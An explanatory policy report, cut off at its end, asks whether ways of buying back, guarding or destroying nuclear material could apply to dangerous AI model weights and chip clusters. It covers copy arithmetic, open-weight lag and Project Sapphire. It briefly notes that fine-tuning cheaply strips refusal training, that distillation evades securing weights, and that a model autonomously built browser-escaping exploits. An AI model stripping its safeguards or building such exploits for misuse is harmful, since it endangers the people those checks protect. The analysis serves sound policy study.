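# Buying back, securing or destroying dangerous AI model weights and compute: lessons from the removal of loose nuclear material

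## What fissile material, model weights and AI chips are

Since the early 1990s the United States and its partners have bought, guarded, shipped away and destroyed uranium and plutonium that thieves or hostile states could have turned into nuclear weapons. Much of it belonged to owners who were poor, careless or living through a political collapse. Some researchers now see a similar problem in artificial intelligence (AI). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes handling AI as a national security matter, with governments treating advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. If the comparison holds, the methods used to remove nuclear material might also work for AI. Governments have three decades of experience with nuclear removals, including mistakes, but so far AI has mostly proposals and a few partial precedents.

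AI is often compared to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the scholarly literature, found that authors often use the comparison for purposes that do not depend on the two technologies being alike. The likeness does matter for buying up and destroying dangerous items, because whether that works depends on how heavy they are, how hard they are to make and whether their owners can keep copies.

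### Uranium, plutonium and down-blending

Fissile material consists of atoms whose nuclei split when slow neutrons hit them, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains. Each split releases more neutrons, and with enough material in one place, these split more nuclei in a rapidly growing chain reaction. Weapons builders use plutonium or the uranium isotope U-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% U-235, and enrichment plants raise that share, usually with centrifuges. Uranium with 20% or more U-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), a threshold the US Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* entry also uses. Weapons usually need about 90%. Uranium below 20% is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), which fuels reactors and does not work directly in a bomb.

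The 20% line offers less protection against weapons use than it seems to. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are U-235. A plant has to remove about 965 of the other atoms to reach 20%, but only about 27 more to reach 90%. (These figures ignore the U-235 that a real plant loses along the way.) The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, classes LEU as needing further enrichment before anyone could use it in a weapon. Even so, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), the US nuclear weapons agency planned to seek a new assessment of whether reactor fuels enriched to just under 20% could be used in weapons.

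Plutonium takes another route. A reactor makes it by bombarding uranium with neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel.

Getting fissile material is the hardest step towards a bomb. Enrichment and reprocessing require large industrial plants that few states own and that are difficult to hide, so a terrorist group would have to steal or buy the material. Building the bomb is easier, at least with HEU. The simplest design fires one piece of HEU into another, and the United States dropped such a bomb on Hiroshima without a full test beforehand. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, estimates that a terrorist organisation would need about 25 kilograms of HEU for a crude device.

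Twenty-five kilograms is a very small fraction of the world's stocks. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) estimates that there were about 1,250 tons of HEU in May 2022, plus or minus 125, and about 550 tons of separated plutonium, spread over more than 20 countries. The margin of error on the HEU alone is enough material for some 5,000 crude bombs. Some of the material spread during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors to win allies. The International Panel on Fissile Materials counts about forty states without nuclear weapons that received reactors fueled with weapon-grade uranium.

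An owner of HEU can make it unusable in weapons and still sell the result, which makes removal attractive. Down-blending means mixing HEU with uranium of lower enrichment until the mixture is LEU. Workers first convert both ingredients to the same chemical form, as the WISE Uranium Project's *Uranium Downblending* describes, and then combine them. If the HEU has enrichment *h*, the diluting uranium has enrichment *b* and the target is *t*, each kilogram of HEU needs (*h* − *t*) / (*t* − *b*) kilograms of diluting uranium. Bringing one kilogram of 93% material down to 4% with natural uranium takes (93 − 4) / (4 − 0.7), or about 27 kilograms, and yields about 28 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel. Anyone who wanted the weapons material back would need an enrichment plant.

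### The Soviet collapse and the Nunn-Lugar programme

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its fissile material remained, but the state that had guarded it was gone. In the summer of 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, revealed a stock of up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU), far more than American analysts had assumed. In a declassified cable from July 1994, published by the National Security Archive (2014), a research group at George Washington University, the US embassy in Moscow reported that workers at the weapons laboratories Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 had gone three months without pay. The embassy said that having unpaid and demoralised staff made thefts more likely, though it did not claim that thefts would follow. Two Russian officials had been less worried in January 1992, when they told the embassy that press stories about nuclear smuggling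 were unreliable.

The United States responded with the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which Congress founded at the end of 1991. Most people call it Nunn-Lugar after its sponsors, the Democratic senator Sam Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. It paid to dismantle and secure weapons in the former Soviet states. In November 1992 the two senators visited Kazakhstan, where President Nursultan Nazarbayev asked what share of the funds his country could count on. Lugar mentioned $100 million to $200 million for destroying missiles and silos, and possibly more for removing and storing warheads. Nunn told reporters that month that scientists who knew how to build weapons of mass destruction were struggling to look after their families. The programme was therefore concerned at first with missiles, warheads and scientists as much as with loose uranium. Its first major operation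 to secure vulnerable material was Project Sapphire, in Kazakhstan in 1994.

### Weights, checkpoints and copies

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. This can take months and a great many chips. The result is a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

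A model's weights take much more effort to produce than to store or copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive lighter than a phone. Copying the file leaves the original intact. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to check compliance with AI rules through hardware, lists this as one of the main limits of the nuclear comparison, because no physical constraint like those on fissile material slows the spread of weights once someone has access to them.

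A model also rarely exists as just one file. Developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at different points in training, and they keep variants for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions several snapshots and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable, the public product, has stricter safeguards. Other models are kept internal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it has no plans to release. Anyone trying to remove a dangerous model would have to account for all of these files, including ones with no product name.

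Some safeguards on AI models are classifiers, separate programs that monitor a conversation and block it when it turns to a subject such as bioweapons. A thief who copies the weights does not get these classifiers. Other safeguards are trained into the weights themselves, so that the model refuses dangerous requests, but these can also be removed. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, removes common guardrails easily and cheaply. Refusal training is therefore a poor substitute for down-blending, which cannot be reversed without an enrichment plant.

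Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) praises these models because start-ups can adapt them, academic researchers can examine them, and firms with sensitive data can run them without sending that data to a vendor. But nobody can recall the weights once others have downloaded them. Anthropic has taken the position that people should test whether a given open model adds to the risk instead of deciding in advance.

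A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because it requires only access to the outputs. Anthropic (2026) listed distillation among seven areas of misuse in which it had disrupted operations between December 2025 and August 2026.

### Chips and clusters

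AI chips are processors built for training and running models. Because owners mix different chips, analysts often express capacity in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. A chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes in memory, so the trillion-weight model above would need at least 13 just to load. Serving many users or training a new model takes far more. Owners therefore network chips into clusters.

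Chips are the part of AI that most resembles fissile material. They are physical objects, expensive and hard to make, with a concentrated supply chain. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that analysts have found a correlation above 95% between the computing power used on a model and its scores on standard tests. That correlation is a good reason to watch large clusters, but it is little help in estimating how few chips a thief would need to run a model someone else has already trained.

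AI chips and models differ from fissile material in several ways. Chips give off no radiation, so radiation detectors at borders will not find them. Klyman and Piliero stress that a nuclear programme can produce electricity without ever making bomb-grade material, whereas no separate "mode" divides peaceful AI from harmful AI. In one respect a chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium, because it is a machine for producing the dangerous thing and can be used again to produce more.

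### When a set of weights is dangerous

Most model weights, such as those of a spelling corrector, are harmless and don't need to be bought back. Dangerous weights are those that would seriously help their holder kill large numbers of people or break into critical systems. Two companies' assessments from September 2026 suggest that such weights now exist.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the stronger evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra is the first to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. To qualify, a model must be able either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general instruction. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected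 that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate exercise with human experts, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

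Anthropic's evidence, on biology and chemistry, is less clear. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached this threshold but says it is hard to be fully confident. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with the model rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it zero.

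Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not reach its higher threshold, CB-2, which covers models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons. It reached the same verdict on the successor, Mythos 5.2, in November. Mowshowitz's commentary on that release, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the verdict but called such threshold decisions "a function of vibes". The trend towards more dangerous capabilities is clearer than how close a given model is to the threshold. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) held that its best model at the time could not help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons. Anthropic wrote that a later model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

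The cyber finding deserves more weight than the biological one because people can test an exploit by running it, but nobody is going to build the pathogen to check the advice. Both companies also evaluated their own work. Still, it would be odd to wait for certainty when no one can recall the files once they are released.

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to guard their model weights, unlike the owner of an abandoned uranium store. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and Anthropic lists controls against the theft of weights among its protections. But Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were already free to download. If that pattern continues, abilities like Astra's will reach holders with much weaker security.

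### Buying, securing and destroying

Governments facing dangerous material in the wrong hands have had three broad options, and each has a possible AI version.

- **Buying** means paying the holder to give the thing up. It is one form of removal, which covers any taking of dangerous material out of its holder's possession, paid or unpaid. Payment brings the problem of moral hazard: it can encourage the conduct it is meant to end.
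- **Securing in place** leaves the thing with its holder and improves the guards, locks, accounting and staff conditions.
- **Destroying** means down-blending for HEU, physical wrecking for chips and the erasure of every copy for weights. A buyer can follow chips to the shredder with a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held them from hand-over to destruction. For weights, computer scientists have devised proofs of secure erasure, in which a device shows that its memory was overwritten by answering questions about the new contents. Such a proof covers that device and no other.

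These options apply to three targets. The first is the weights themselves. The second is the stranded cluster, a group of networked AI chips whose owner can no longer pay for it, lawfully use it or protect it, such as one in a bankrupt data centre. The third is the insecure holder, a company, laboratory or state that has dangerous weights or chips and cannot keep thieves out. Because the problem is the holder's poor security, a buyer who removes one file may find another in its place a few months later.

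As of December 2026, no government or private body appears to run a programme to buy model weights or chips for safety reasons. One proposal, a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would gather chips at declared sites, partly so that states could destroy them if they had to.

The nearest thing to a buyback of AI chips is a UK government plan, announced in June 2026, to offer to buy them directly from British technology firms. The trade publication Capacity puts the sum at £400 million, with £150 million for chips that run trained models and £250 million for more specialised processors later. The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* gives the motive as keeping those companies in the country. The money comes from the budget for a new national supercomputer, so the chips will be used, whereas a safety buyback would have to take chips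 out of use.

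## When removing weights or chips would reduce the danger

A government that wants to remove dangerous AI weights or chips first has to decide whether doing so would make anyone safer. Removing highly enriched uranium (HEU) usually does, for reasons that seem obvious. For AI, those reasons need to be stated explicitly, because weights and chips share only some of the properties that make uranium worth removing.

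### Four tests taken from uranium

Suppose a government buys 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU), roughly enough for one crude bomb, from a poor research institute. The world's stock of HEU is finite, so the purchase leaves 25 kilograms less for thieves to steal. The metal can only be in one place, so the institute no longer has it after the sale. Making more would take an enrichment plant, which the institute cannot build. If the institute wants to give up all its uranium, it can, because it can weigh what it has in storage.

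These facts give four tests for anything else a government might remove: whether the stock is finite, whether each item is in one place, whether replacing it is slow and costly, and whether the holder can hand over everything. Failing even one test can keep a purchase from reducing the danger. If the stock is unlimited, thieves can steal from another source. If the seller can make a replacement in a month, the buyer will soon have to pay again, and the first payment may have encouraged the seller to make it.

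| | HEU | Unreleased weights | Open weights | Chip cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite stock | Yes | Only while few people hold them | No | Yes, but growing fast |
| In one place | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Slow, costly replacement | Yes | For some months | No, anyone can download them again | Yes |
| Complete hand-over | Yes | Only if the holder is honest and knows of every copy | No | Yes, if records exist |

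### Copies and the arithmetic of surrender

Weights do worst on the second test, because a seller can copy them in under an hour before handing them over. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a link carrying 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about 13 minutes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around that size. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At one byte each, copying them over the same link would take 37 minutes.

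The buyer therefore has to rely on the seller's honesty, and each extra seller makes it less likely that every copy is surrendered. Suppose five holders of the same weights each have a 90% chance of surrendering all their copies. If those chances are independent, the chance that no copy remains is 0.9^5, or 59%. Raising it to 95% would require each holder to be about 99% reliable. With twenty holders at 90% each, the chance falls to 12%. If the chances are not independent, the result for five holders could be higher or lower. It rises towards 90% if the same pressures make all five honest or all five dishonest, and falls to 50% in the worst case.

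Five equally reliable owners of equal amounts of uranium would be much less of a worry, because on average they would give up 90% of the material, which would prevent most of the possible bombs. But a single leftover copy of a model works as well as the original, and its owner can make five copies within an hour.

Still, removing four copies out of five can reduce the danger. A hidden copy defeats the purchase if its holder means harm, but many holders are merely careless, and the danger is then theft. Suppose thieves have an independent 10% chance each year of stealing the file from each of five careless holders. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With only one holder left, it is 10%, a cut of about three quarters. This gain lasts until the first successful theft, after which it hardly matters how many of the original holders are left.

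Poor security is a reason to buy out a holder, but it also means that someone may already have copied the weights. The holder may not have noticed because, unlike stealing uranium, copying weights leaves the original in place. If there is a 30% chance of an earlier, unnoticed theft, then even with a perfectly honest seller, the buyer has only a 70% chance that no copy remains elsewhere.

### What removing a cluster prevents

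Chips do much better on the tests. A cluster is in one place, and a buyer can count the chips and compare the count with the purchase records, though Barnett warns that smuggled chips may have no such records. Replacements must come from very few suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the AI supply chain with the equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls. Each of those nuclear items has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

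Chips do worst on the finite-stock test. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so yearly additions grow about 2.5 times each year. A cluster equal to 1% of this year's additions will equal only 0.4% of next year's. Removing a cluster of that size therefore changes the world's total less and less, though it may still matter a great deal to its owner. About 72% of the computing power the newsletter has tracked since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, so an owner anywhere else could find a lost cluster hard to replace.

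Buying a stranded cluster of 10,000 chips could stop somebody from training a dangerous model, but it would do almost nothing about a thief who already has one. By Barnett's figures, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can load a trillion-weight model, so even a cluster within that strict limit could run stolen weights.

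The benefit of buying chips also depends on who would get them otherwise. If a bankrupt firm's cluster is about to go to a well-guarded cloud company, a government that outbids the company spends public money to remove very little danger. The same purchase is much easier to justify if the likely buyer is a smuggler.

### How long the effect lasts

Down-blended uranium stays harmless unless somebody enriches it again. Removing weights mostly buys time, because other developers are working towards the same abilities. A rough estimate of the time bought is

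*T* = *p* × min(*L*, *R*)

Here *p* is the chance that no copy survives, *L* is the time until anyone can download an equally dangerous model, and *R* is the time until the people the buyer is worried about could build one themselves. The formula counts removal as a complete failure if any copy survives, which is too harsh where the danger is theft from a careless holder.

For *L*, the usual starting point is the lag between closed models and open-weight ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model has to have the strictly higher score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and counted back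 from the day each model's weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1.

These averages probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers push harder for good scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

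More importantly, a buyer needs to know how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in the dangerous ability, which can differ from their lag in general ability. The best figures are for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor 6 to 7 months behind.

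The gap is even wider for the hardest work. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in July, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Developers can also widen the gap on purpose. Maier describes how Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights.

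Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable planning figure for hacking. AISI cautions against applying its result to other abilities, so anyone buying a model because it is dangerous in biology would have much less evidence for an estimate.

### Building the model again

*R* depends on how much computing power it takes to reach a given ability, and that amount is falling quickly, though nobody knows exactly how quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found it fell by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) got a median factor of about 10 a year from individual pairs of models, with a spread from 2 to 400, and called the method quite unreliable. One of the highest estimates is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published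 Barnett's study and the draft treaty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, but its author says his answer might change from day to day.

Buying weights from a developer that keeps its chips, data and staff is a bit like buying uranium and leaving the enrichment plant running, because the developer can train the model again. Suppose a government buys the weights of a model that took four months to train but leaves the developer its cluster. If the computing power required falls by a factor of 10 in a year, the developer could repeat the run a year later in about 12 days. Even a twofold fall, at the low end of the range, would cut the time to two months, and a 50-fold fall would cut it to less than three days.

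People without a large cluster have to wait longer. If the training run cost $100 million and they have $1 million, the cost must fall a hundredfold. This takes log(100) / log(*r*) years, where *r* is the factor by which the cost falls each year. The wait is two years if the cost falls tenfold a year, and from 14 months to more than six and a half years across Epoch AI's range.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement in algorithms appears only in large training runs. Epoch AI describes one of its comparisons, in which a modern design needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older one in a tiny run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times bigger. If the pattern holds, somebody with few chips gets less of the yearly gain, and removing large clusters holds people back for longer than the headline rates imply. Epoch AI finds the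 argument plausible but points out that the experiments were very small, so applying the results to real models means extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000.

Distillation can make buying back weights less effective, because a seller who has saved a large store of the model's outputs could use them to recover much of the ability just sold. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the computing power used to train the original. Dangerous capabilities may transfer less well, though. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* gives distillation as a possible reason the model is weak at exploits. This would make sense if the original developer's classifiers block the outputs that a copier would need.

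### The same purchase in June and in December

A purchase can lose its value within months. Suppose a start-up has poor security, no money left, and an unreleased model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was at the closed-weight frontier in June 2026. That month, a government buys the weights and the cluster, and it is 90% confident that no copy remains.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. AISI then tested it on three new simulated networks, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well. Neither completed the hardest network. So *L* was about five months, and *R* was probably longer because the start-up had lost its cluster. The purchase therefore gained 0.9 × 5, or about four and a half months. If five start-ups had held the same file, each with a 90% chance of full surrender,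 the gain would have been about three months.

Now suppose the government takes until December to decide. The file and the start-up's security haven't changed, but anyone can now download a model with the same hacking ability. *L* is zero, and the government gets only the value of the chips for its money. Open models are already useful to attackers. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

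A buyer in June could not have known that the answer would be five months and would have had to rely on the lag estimates, as a buyer today would. Claude Fable 5.2, which had been out for about a month, scored 368 on Raschka's index on December 3, against 337 for the best open-weight model. If the usual four-month lag applies, removing an equivalent model from an insecure holder now would gain about three months. Removing a model that is still ahead of everything on public sale would gain more time, because the lag only starts when a developer releases something comparable.

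Speed matters a great deal because negotiations that last half a year could use up the entire benefit. The delay is also valuable only if someone uses it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Half a year is a useful amount of time for patching software, but not very long for preparing hospitals and vaccines against a new pathogen.

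Stopping many developers instead of one would not necessarily produce a longer delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The delay depends on how far behind the next developer is, and buying out one developer does not change that.

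### Whether the nuclear comparison survives

Klyman and Piliero doubt that nuclear-style controls can work for AI models. They argue that once somebody has developed a dangerous model, preventing its spread will be "next to impossible due to the nature of software". They also say there are too many developers, with companies building 51 notable models in 2023 and governments building two. They would rather have states agree on how to behave, as Presidents Obama and Xi did in 2015 when they promised not to steal intellectual property by hacking.

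They are right about released models. Open weights fail all four tests, and no amount of money changes that. But a model that one company keeps on its own servers fails the one-place test and might pass the others, because it has few holders, outsiders cannot download it, and for some months nobody else may be able to build its equal.

Barnett makes a more troubling argument, because it also applies to unreleased models. A state that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might have no way to prove it to other states. Between rivals, this objection seems close to decisive, and proofs of secure erasure help only with devices that inspectors know about. A bankrupt company that wants to get rid of its model is an easier case. The buyer does not need evidence that would satisfy an enemy, and reducing five badly guarded copies to one is already an improvement.

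There is less disagreement about chips. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control computing power, since few countries make the necessary processors. Belfield goes further and thinks the concentrated supply chain makes the nuclear comparison more appealing. He also says that some developments would make his proposals much weaker, including big improvements in algorithms and advances in distributed training, which spreads one training run over many separate clusters.

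The first of those conditions is already coming true, by a factor of between 2 and 50 a year if Epoch AI's range is right. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse. He writes that if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through computing power would probably become infeasible. Buying up clusters would also be pointless by then, so a government that thinks chip removal is worthwhile has a reason to begin while dangerous models still take thousands of chips to train.

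## How loose uranium was removed, from Kazakhstan in 1994 to Venezuela in 2026

If half a year of negotiation can eliminate the benefit of removing an AI model, the causes of delay in the nuclear cases matter. Project Sapphire, the 1994 operation in Kazakhstan, took about fourteen months from the first offer to the last flight, but the Americans who did the physical work were in the country for only six weeks. Governments spent most of the remaining time deciding what to do, who could pay and whom to tell.

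### The offer from the Ulba plant

The uranium was at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, an industrial town in eastern Kazakhstan. It was left over from a Soviet nuclear submarine project that ended in 1981, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*. Ulba had made almost half of the fuel pellets for Soviet-type power reactors. After the Soviet collapse, its Russian orders stopped and its employees went unpaid for months, as Kassenova describes in *Project Sapphire* (2022).

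Few officials in the new state knew what the plant held. According to *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), the Pentagon's official history of the Nunn-Lugar programme, the discovery came in the autumn of 1992, when the plant's director, Vitalii Mette, told the head of Kazakhstan's atomic energy agency that one building contained more than 1,000 containers of HEU. Kazakhstan was preparing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, which would bring IAEA inspectors to its plants. In July 1993 President Nazarbayev and his advisers concluded that they had to guard the uranium to the IAEA's standards or get rid of it.

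In September Mette approached Andy Weber, a political-military officer at the US embassy, and the two met in an office belonging to a hunting-equipment company. They met again later that day, this time with the ambassador, William Courtney. Mette told the Americans about the uranium but not its quantity or enrichment level. Kassenova writes that Kazakhstan's leaders had made the decision and deliberately chose an informal channel.

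Other accounts give different versions of how the embassy heard the news. In the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*, Weber first hears about Ulba from his mechanic. In *Eliminating Kazakhstan's Nuclear Secret*, from ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, the science minister tells an embassy officer during a skiing trip. These accounts could all be true if the embassy heard the news more than once.

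In December 1993, a messenger from Mette handed Weber a note with the details: "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos." This was enough uranium for more than 20 crude bombs. Officials in Washington urgently asked the embassy for more information, then did nothing for a month. Kassenova suggests that they were busy with Ukraine's nuclear weapons and North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors, and that nobody had a template for such an operation.

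### Checking what the plant had

When Nazarbayev visited Washington in February 1994, Courtney and Weber asked him in confidence whether an American expert could examine the uranium, and he agreed. The expert was Elwood Gift, a nuclear engineer from the Oak Ridge weapons complex in Tennessee. Harahan puts Gift's trip in February, but *Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant* (Gift, 1994) dates the sampling to early March.

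Gift took eight samples. Ulba's own analysts measured four of them the same day, and Oak Ridge later tested them all. The average enrichment was 89.62%, close to the 90% the plant had declared. The samples contained less than 15 grams of uranium altogether, so they could confirm the enrichment but not the size of the stock, which would require opening and weighing every container.

The visit also showed how easily a thief could have got in. Courtney recalled a metal fence that a woman opened, primitive padlocks and no proper alarms. People drove private cars in and out without being checked. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, staff recorded the quantities by hand in books.

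Gift and Weber also found crates labelled for shipment to Iran, which alarmed Washington. Accounts of the find differ. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, mentions empty canisters with Tehran addresses, while RFE/RL describes crates of beryllium, a metal used in nuclear warheads, that never left the plant. Ulba workers told Courtney that the crates did not contain weapons-grade uranium, but nobody confirmed what was in them. Time's *Arms Control* adds that Iran had reportedly bought some low-grade uranium from the plant in 1992. There is fairly good evidence that Iran was interested in Ulba, but only weak evidence that it was close to buying the HEU.

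### From a decision to an order

Jeffrey Starr, a Pentagon official, led a team from several agencies that had to choose between guarding the uranium where it was and taking it away. The Manassas Journal Messenger calls guarding the "cheap option" and says the team rejected it because Kazakhstan's political future was uncertain. But *Project Sapphire* (1995), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes guarding as expensive, with a large initial investment and regular upkeep payments. Starr also told the magazine the United States would never have been sure how secure the uranium was.

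As the Soviet Union's heir, Russia could have claimed the uranium. Its ministries at first denied knowing about the stock, and Mette later said that Kazakhstan had offered it to Russia, which refused it. A junior official at the Russian atomic energy ministry asked for a share of the proceeds. Starr's team then took the matter to a higher level. Vice President Al Gore wrote to Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin, carefully avoiding asking permission, and Nazarbayev telephoned President Boris Yeltsin, who said that Russia would not interfere. By late June 1994 the diplomatic obstacles were gone.

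It still took Washington more than three months to give the order. The Nunn-Lugar law did not specifically authorise the Pentagon to pay for nuclear material and bring it to the United States, so each use of the money required long consultations with lawyers. Bringing the uranium to Tennessee also required a public environmental assessment. Starr's team left out the amount and chemistry of the material because they feared thieves would reach Ulba first. Tennessee was about to elect a governor and two senators. The energy secretary briefed the candidates in August, hoping none would make the shipment a campaign issue, and none of them leaked the plan.

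President Clinton signed the order on October 7. Laura Holgate, who worked on the operation at the Defense Department, said afterwards that the US government "ought to be ashamed of itself" over the delay. Courtney was more forgiving and pointed out that the United States had never done anything like it. Both have a point, but the delay was also dangerous, because by the end of the summer a worrying number of people knew about the uranium, and the departure planned for November 1 was being pushed back into the Kazakh winter.

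### Four weeks of packing

The team had 31 members: 25 technicians from the contractor that ran Oak Ridge, a communications specialist, a doctor and four people from the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency. They had practised over the summer in a mock-up of the Ulba warehouse. Three C-5 transport planes, the largest in the US Air Force, carried the team and its own laboratory, heaters, generators and food.

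Packing lasted from October 14 to November 11. According to the *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, a declassified military review, the technicians worked twelve hours a day, six days a week. They emptied 1,032 containers holding about 2,200 kilograms of material, including uranium metal, oxide pellets, fuel rods, contaminated graphite and production residues. They handled it in glove boxes, sealed cases with gloves built into the walls, and baked some of it dry. They then put it into small steel cans and packed the cans into 448 shipping drums.

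Much of the uranium was mixed with beryllium, which reflects neutrons. Too much beryllium in one drum could have helped start a chain reaction. The proportion varied from container to container, so the team had to analyse the material as they worked.

The military reviewers found that the technicians could solve every technical problem, but they harshly criticized the team's handling of secrets and its leadership. Team members discussed classified details in the hotel where foreigners could hear them, and some revealed sensitive information in calls home. The team had no secure line to the embassy, so it sent carefully worded reports over open ones. One Ulba employee gave the Americans false information and took two of them, who were wearing respirators, into a building where beryllium and uranium were on fire. The reviewers recommended a more experienced commander, with a technical leader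 under him.

The flight home also went badly. The plan called for five C-5s, but only three had reached Turkey, and the duty officers could not say where the others were. Bad weather, mechanical faults and outdated forecasts delayed the mission by several days. The first plane landed on November 19, and trucks carrying half the uranium slid over black ice on the way to meet it. Airport workers cleared the runway with a jet engine mounted on a truck. The first plane left on November 20 and two more followed the next day, flying non-stop to Delaware. Guarded trucks took the drums to Oak Ridge, and a contractor later down-blended the uranium for reactor fuel.

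### How much there was

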